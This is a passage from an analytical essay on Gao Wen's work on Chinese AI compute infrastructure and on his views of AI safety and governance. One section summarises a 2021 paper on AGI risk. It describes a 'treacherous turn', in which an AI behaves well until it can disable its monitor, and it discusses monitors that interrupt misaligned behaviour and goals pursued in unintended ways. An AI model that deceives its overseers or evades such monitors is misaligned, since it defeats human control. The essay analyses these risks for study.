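Huawei also has to draw developers away from CUDA. In September 2025 it promised to make its equivalent, CANN, open source by the end of that year, according to Caixin. Xu compared Nvidia's hold on programmers to Apple's hold on iPhone users, and expected engineers to switch if they could no longer get Nvidia's chips.

Gao's laboratory had already been helping them switch. His slides describe campaigns in 2021 in which volunteers converted more than 70 models to MindSpore, over 60% of the converted models in Huawei's public collection. The work was useful, but the campaigns' large share suggests that few outsiders were converting models without the laboratory's encouragement.

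Gao uses open release to attract more of them. A university that can download a trained model, its code and its data can build on them without paying for the original training run. In the slides, Gao described PanGu-α's model, code and data as open and contrasted it with GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only as a service. When Zeng and colleagues published their paper in April 2021, they had released the code for splitting models across chips but were still deciding how to share the models and whether to share all of the data.

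The slides also describe two code-sharing sites. OpenI (启智) develops selected projects, while iHub collects as many as it can and had more than 26,000 at the time. Many of these were copies of projects hosted elsewhere. Gao called iHub a strategic store of open-source resources for China. If American sites cut off Chinese users, the copies would remain available, although Chinese programmers would have to maintain them without the original developers.

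### China Computing Net

Many Chinese cities have built AI computing centres, and some are partly idle while developers elsewhere wait for capacity. Gao's answer is C2NET (中国算力网), a network of computing clusters with Cloud Brain II as its main hub. By July 2026, the network connected more than 40 clusters with different kinds of chip in over 20 cities, according to Nanfang Daily.

Gao often compares the network to the power grid. In a policy brief from 2024, MERICS quoted his prediction that "in a few years, computing power will be like today's electricity": users would pay for it online without caring where it came from. He gave a much longer timetable at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 18 July 2026. He divided the work into three stages, according to DoNews's *高文院士详解中国算力网三阶段发展路径* (2026):

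- Connecting the computing centres, which was 70% complete, with about 70% of the country's AI compute on a monitoring and scheduling platform.
- Having the centres work together, with software assigning jobs to them, which would take about five years.
- Making compute as easy to use as electricity, which was still more than ten years away.

DoNews published an AI-generated summary of the talk, so the exact figures may be unreliable. But the first is close to the figure in a headline that September in the overseas edition of the People's Daily, which reported that more than 60% of China's compute was being monitored. Monitoring only lets the operator see what capacity is available, and users cannot yet draw on all of it.

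Sending separate jobs to different cities is fairly easy because each job runs in one place. Training a single model across several cities is much harder because of the delay in communication between them. Light takes about ten milliseconds to travel through 2,000 kilometres of optical fibre, 5,000 times the two-microsecond delay that Gao's slides give for communication inside Cloud Brain II.

The amount of data is also a problem. If two sites each train a copy of PanGu-α, they have to exchange a correction for every parameter at each step. At two bytes per correction, sending the 414 gigabytes would take 33 seconds over a line of 100 gigabits a second. PanGu-α's training had 260,000 steps, so each step in the example above lasts only 8 to 16 seconds. The chips would be idle most of the time unless the engineers used faster lines, compressed the data or exchanged it less often.

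Liu Yunjie, a networking specialist from the same academy as Gao, thinks better networks can solve this. In *发展中国的“算力高铁”* (2026), an article for the party journal Qiushi, Liu wrote that Chinese engineers had trained a large model across 2,000 kilometres at 98% of the efficiency of a single cluster. Ordinary internet connections would not be good enough. Liu reports that losing more than 0.5% of data packets halves the transfer efficiency, and losing more than 1% brings it close to zero. The test linked two sites on a dedicated line, which is much easier than linking 40 clusters that share a network and use different chips.

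The mixture of chips may be the bigger obstacle, because processors from different companies use different software, number formats and links. Cunningham found little public evidence that anyone had trained a single model on chips from several companies. C2NET can still help by moving smaller experiments and users' requests to other chips, which leaves the large Ascend clusters free for training.

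A shared computing network also needs cities and companies to share what they have built. MERICS warned of bureaucratic infighting and wasteful investment, and the head of China's National Data Administration told local governments to avoid "blind and disorderly" construction. Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist and political adviser, argued in 2024 that so many competing models had spread compute too thinly, and wanted the state to concentrate it on a few national projects. A shared network makes scattered centres more useful, but someone must still decide which developer should get the most capacity.

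### The national prize and Gao's research base

On 8 July 2026 the Chinese government gave the Cloud Brain project a first prize in its National Science and Technology Progress Awards. Peng Cheng Laboratory shared the prize with Huawei, Peking University, Tsinghua University, the AI company iFlytek and the three state telecom operators. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *2025年度国家科学技术奖揭晓* that the project worked on links between chips, the scheduling of large clusters, and software.

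Xiong (2026), in *国产智算系统研制取得重大创新*, reports that the project's design served as the model for 25 computing centres and led companies to build more than ten clusters of 10,000 Ascend chips each. Xiong also reports that total shipments of the related chips had passed one million, broadly in line with McGuire's middle estimate of Huawei's production. On the same day, Zhong (2026), in *2025年度国家科学技术奖揭晓，广东这些高校和单位传捷报！*, reported that Cloud Brain had supported the development of over a thousand Chinese models. Nanfang Daily put the number at nearly a thousand and added that outside users get 70% of Cloud Brain II's time.

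These figures come from celebratory coverage of a state prize for carrying out state policy, so they are better evidence of how widely people use the system than of how well it performs. In the same coverage, Xiong wrote that the project had solved China's dependence on others for advanced AI compute, but Feng and colleagues wrote only that it had eased that dependence. The delay to Cloud Brain III and the shortage of chips support the weaker claim.

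Two months later, on 13 September 2026, Gao made a broader proposal at the Pujiang Innovation Forum in Shanghai, where Sun and Zheng reported him saying that China should build a national AI base for scientific research. It would combine computing clusters, scientific data and automated laboratories so that researchers could analyse data, run models and improve their experiments in one system. He also called for faster and more flexible research funding, judging research by more than published papers, and closer ties between laboratories and manufacturers.

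He said the purpose of the base was to create an "independent and controllable" (自主可控) innovation ecosystem. This is the official Chinese phrase for technology whose design and supply foreigners cannot cut off. China has come closest to this in chip design and in software such as MindSpore. It has more trouble with manufacturing, where export controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory still hold it back. Better clusters and networks can help China use its existing chips more effectively, but they don't increase the number it can produce.

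## How competition bears on his views of safety and governance

Gao is the last of seven authors on *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The paper warns that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster than people can follow, would by default end in disaster. Less than four years later, Gao wrote in the People's Daily that whoever reached strong AI first would control its later development. He does not explain in either text how a country should race towards a technology that might escape its control.

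It seems fair to treat the main ideas of the 2021 paper as Gao's, although he is listed last on it, a place that usually goes to a senior researcher and doesn't show how much he wrote. He presented much the same analysis himself on 5 July 2024, at a forum on AI safety in Shanghai. Concordia AI (2024), the Beijing organisation that hosted the forum, reported that he proposed making models easier to interpret, controlling their values, setting technical standards and working with other countries. All four proposals are in the 2021 paper.

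### The 2021 paper on losing control of AI

Liu and colleagues describe AGI as a system capable of many kinds of intelligent behaviour, and they associate it with consciousness. They thought reaching it would take more than improving the AI of the time, and they put more hope in "neurocomputers", machines that imitate the brain's circuits. By February 2025 Gao was writing that large models would remain the main route to AGI for the foreseeable future. Parts of Liu and colleagues' paper therefore concern machines that nobody has built, although the concerns it raises about control apply to large models too.

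The paper traces the danger to three sources:

- **Models that nobody can explain.** If people cannot see how a system reaches its conclusions, they cannot confirm that it is pursuing the goal they gave it. A hospital might know how often a diagnostic machine is right without knowing which factors it considered.
- **Unreliable algorithms and hardware.** A European rocket failed because its software produced a number too long for the hardware to store. Hackers could also break into AGI systems and steal data.
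- **Uncontrollable consciousness.** An AGI that designs the rules of its own development could soon outgrow human understanding.

Liu and colleagues then explain why testing may not reveal the problem. They use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI obeys people while they can control it and stops once it has surpassed them. Good behaviour early in development would then be poor evidence of good behaviour later. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* also cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, so it draws on the same literature as Western researchers who worry about losing control of AI.

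Their main technical proposal divides an AGI into one network that holds its values and another that carries out its actions. They think the value network would be too complicated to restrain directly, so engineers should write explicit rules limiting what the action network can do. A separate system would monitor the AGI's behaviour over time and interrupt it if its actions suggested the wrong values. This could stop a harmful act that the monitor detects, but it would be much less useful in the case they describe, where an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to disable the monitor.

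They also want developers to choose an AGI's motives before it becomes more capable than people, but find problems with each method. Rules cannot cover every situation, and an AI might achieve a goal in an unintended way. For example, an AI told to make people smile might stimulate their facial muscles. Developers could limit an AI's ambitions or start with one whose motives are acceptable, but those motives might change as it became more intelligent. Training it to acquire human values might work better, but those values are the product of millions of years of evolution, and reproducing them fully might require simulating an entire human brain.

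The paper also contradicts itself on what AGI should be. It recommends research that would let AGI "learn to learn" and develop something like human consciousness, but its conclusion says AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative. It never explains how engineers could build a system with both properties.

Liu and colleagues give little space to rivalry between states. They ask how people can control AI weapons and avoid a harmful arms race, but they don't answer. They call for all humanity to concentrate its scientific strengths on making AGI beneficial, and their example of cooperation is a 2018 declaration on AI by 25 European Union members. They mention that the United States has its own commission on AI and national security, but they don't propose the country as a partner.

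The authors do say that China is behind in one respect, research on AGI safety. They write that Chinese universities and companies pay more attention to developing AI than to making it safe, and they want China to train more specialists.

They also cite the Chinese computer scientist Zhou Zhihua for the view that researchers should not actively pursue AGI, and Huang Tiejun, one of Gao's co-authors, for the reply that humanity will not remain satisfied with weak AI. In practice they side with Huang, since they recommend safeguards, codes of conduct for researchers and a "controlled intelligence explosion", but do not recommend stopping.

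### Three meanings of safety

Some of the difficulty in interpreting Gao comes from the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*), which means both safety and security. In discussions of AI it can refer to three different aims: a supply of technology that foreigners cannot cut off, protection of data and computer systems, and human control over powerful AI. Progress towards one may do nothing for the others. Gao deals with all three, but in different places:

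| Text | Secure supply | Data and systems | Human control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides for AI for Good | Stored copies of open-source code | Main subject of the safety part | Absent |
| AGI risk paper, 2021 | Absent | Hacking, data leaks, malicious components | Main subject |
| Shanghai talk, 2024 (organiser's summary) | Absent | Absent | Main subject |
| People's Daily article, 2025 | Domestic chips and core technologies | Data security and privacy | A general aim |

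The slides are the most practical of the four. Gao proposes what he calls a Data Programming Interface, which would let outsiders train models on private data without seeing it. His slogan for it is that the data does not move but the model does. It works as follows:

1. The owner, such as a hospital or a city government, classifies its data by sensitivity and places it on a trusted computing platform.
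2. An outside developer receives samples or simulated data and uses them to write and test a program.
3. The developer sends the program to the platform, where it runs on the full data in an isolated environment that people cannot enter.
4. A filter blocks the original records and lets out only general results, such as a model's parameters.
5. Managers review the results before the developer can take them away.

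The owner can also decide remotely who may use the data, and can therefore sell the right to use it while keeping ownership. Gao wanted several cities to place government data on Peng Cheng Cloud Brain in this way.

The scheme would make a database harder to copy, but it has two weak points. The private data is stored on the platform in its original form, so owners have to trust the platform's operator. A model can also retain personal details from its training data in its parameters, which the filter lets through. Gao recognises that developers might smuggle data out inside their results, but his slides include no method for detecting this.

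The data protection scheme is also a way to speed up development. Gao presents it as resolving the conflict between keeping data private and extracting value from it. If the scheme worked, Chinese developers could train on medical, police and transport records that they otherwise could not use. The scheme does not protect against a model that behaves dangerously after it leaves the platform.

Safety is the last of six recommendations in Gao's People's Daily article. The Chinese text, which Beijing Institute of Technology reprinted, lists four problems to address: data security, algorithmic discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. Gao asks for closer assessment of safety and ethical risks, research on the basic principles of large models and how to control their risks, and technology that can help regulate technology. He also wants "agile" governance, meaning rules that officials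 can adjust quickly and that leave room for development.

In a newspaper essay on Xi's thought, Gao writes that AI development must be "safe and controllable", but he doesn't mention AI that might deceive people or improve itself. This omission doesn't prove that he had stopped worrying about catastrophe. Such an essay is a poor place to speculate about it, and he had discussed AGI risks in public only seven months earlier.

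### Whether rivalry shapes his view of safety

The People's Daily article gives some reason to think that rivalry leads Gao to put development first. He begins with competition, then asks for flexible rules, and ends by saying that China has no time to lose. But rivalry is only one of his reasons for wanting faster development, and he never says that safety must wait because the United States is ahead. The order of his recommendations shows what he chose to emphasise for that audience, but it is weaker evidence of what he would give up if development and safety conflicted.

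Gao may regard self-reliance as a condition of safety. The academy paid for the 2021 paper through a project on the "security and independent, controllable development" of AI, a title that combines the two aims. But none of the texts contains the obvious argument for linking them, which is that a government cannot inspect or repair technology that foreigners design and keep secret, so it needs its own before it can guarantee that AI is safe. The closest is a short passage in the 2021 paper about malicious code in third-party components, which is a danger whether the supplier is foreign or Chinese.

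In the People's Daily article, Gao uses "controllable" (可控) both for a research platform that China owns outright and for AI that develops safely. The shared word makes self-reliance and safety look more closely connected than they are. A country can control its supply of chips without being able to control the models that run on them, and a model that deceives its developers on Nvidia chips could also do so on Huawei's Ascend chips.

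The texts best fit a third explanation, that Gao holds both concerns but has not connected them. In 2025 he made separate recommendations on domestic chips and AI ethics, and neither depended on the other. In 2021 he and his co-authors discussed losing control of AGI without asking who would make its hardware. They even cited Nvidia's CUDA, on which many Chinese developers still depend, as a good example of what standardisation can do.

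Open release is the main exception. In a 2025 article, Gao wrote that sharing models makes AI more transparent and easier to explain, and helps establish common standards. Open models are part of his plan for competing with the United States, and interpretability and standards are two of the safety measures in the 2021 paper. The connection is real but limited. Outside researchers can study an open model more closely, but access to its parameters is not enough to explain its behavior. Anyone who downloads the model can also remove its safeguards, a risk Gao does not mention in the article.

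Rivalry more clearly influences his view of international governance. Gao wants China to help write international AI standards and to join and lead global AI governance, and he expects technological leadership to bring "discourse power", among other rewards. He may sincerely want common rules and still see writing them as another area in which countries compete.

### Slowing down, binding limits and cooperation

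Gao does not call for slower development in the slides, the 2021 paper or the 2025 article, and Concordia AI's summary of his Shanghai talk doesn't mention such a call. The limits he supports are mostly technical standards and restrictions on what an AI system may do. None of these texts includes a proposal for a cap on training compute, a ban on particular capabilities or a treaty binding both China and the United States. His proposal to work with leading foreign AI companies would presumably include American ones, but it concerns industry rather than an agreement between governments.

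Chinese researchers already work under some binding rules. The 2023 trial measures on ethics review of science and technology require institutions to set up an ethics committee if their AI research touches on sensitive areas. Gao commented on ethics review that November, according to the news site ScienceNet. It is unclear whether he wanted stricter rules, because no text of his remarks has been found. In April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other government departments issued the *Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Review and Service Measures (Trial)*, which added rules specifically for AI.

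Other speakers at the 2024 forum asked for firmer commitments than the summary attributes to Gao. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu now at Tsinghua University, wanted clear red lines and 10% of AI research effort devoted to safety. In April 2026 Zhang and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao joined Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in London to sign a statement on AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they called on countries to recognise these as shared threats and work together against them. Prominent scientists in China can evidently support joint action with Westerners in public, so official policy alone does not explain why Gao's proposals are more general.

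### How far he departs from the official line

Xi Jinping combined self-reliance and safety in one programme at the Politburo study session on 25 April 2025. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture this time, on developing and regulating AI. According to Xinhua, Xi called for "independent and controllable" hardware and software and for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". He also told officials to keep the initiative in both developing and governing AI.

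Xi was more specific than Gao had been in February about what the state should do. He spoke of unprecedented risks and wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and an emergency response system, while Gao had asked for risk assessment, research and adaptable rules. Neither man explained how domestic chips would make AI safer.

According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), one of China's seven highest-ranking leaders warned against unrestrained AI competition at the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 2025, before Gao's article appeared. Gao was less cautious about competition than the official line. He describes it as a reason for urgency and does not discuss the danger that it could make countries careless.

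In the 2021 paper, Gao and his co-authors explained how an AI might turn against people and why tests might not reveal the danger in advance. Xinhua's report on the Politburo session contains nothing so specific. Gao's contribution to the Chinese debate on safety is therefore mainly technical, and his proposals for governments are close to existing policy.

Cooperation with Washington would have been difficult in any case. China prefers a central role for the United Nations in governing AI, but White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" centralised control by international bodies, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. That October, China revised its cybersecurity law to promise support for AI research, data and compute, as well as better monitoring of risks.

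Gao's reported speeches in July and September 2026 were about computing networks and research facilities, so they give little indication of whether his views on AI risk have changed since 2024.
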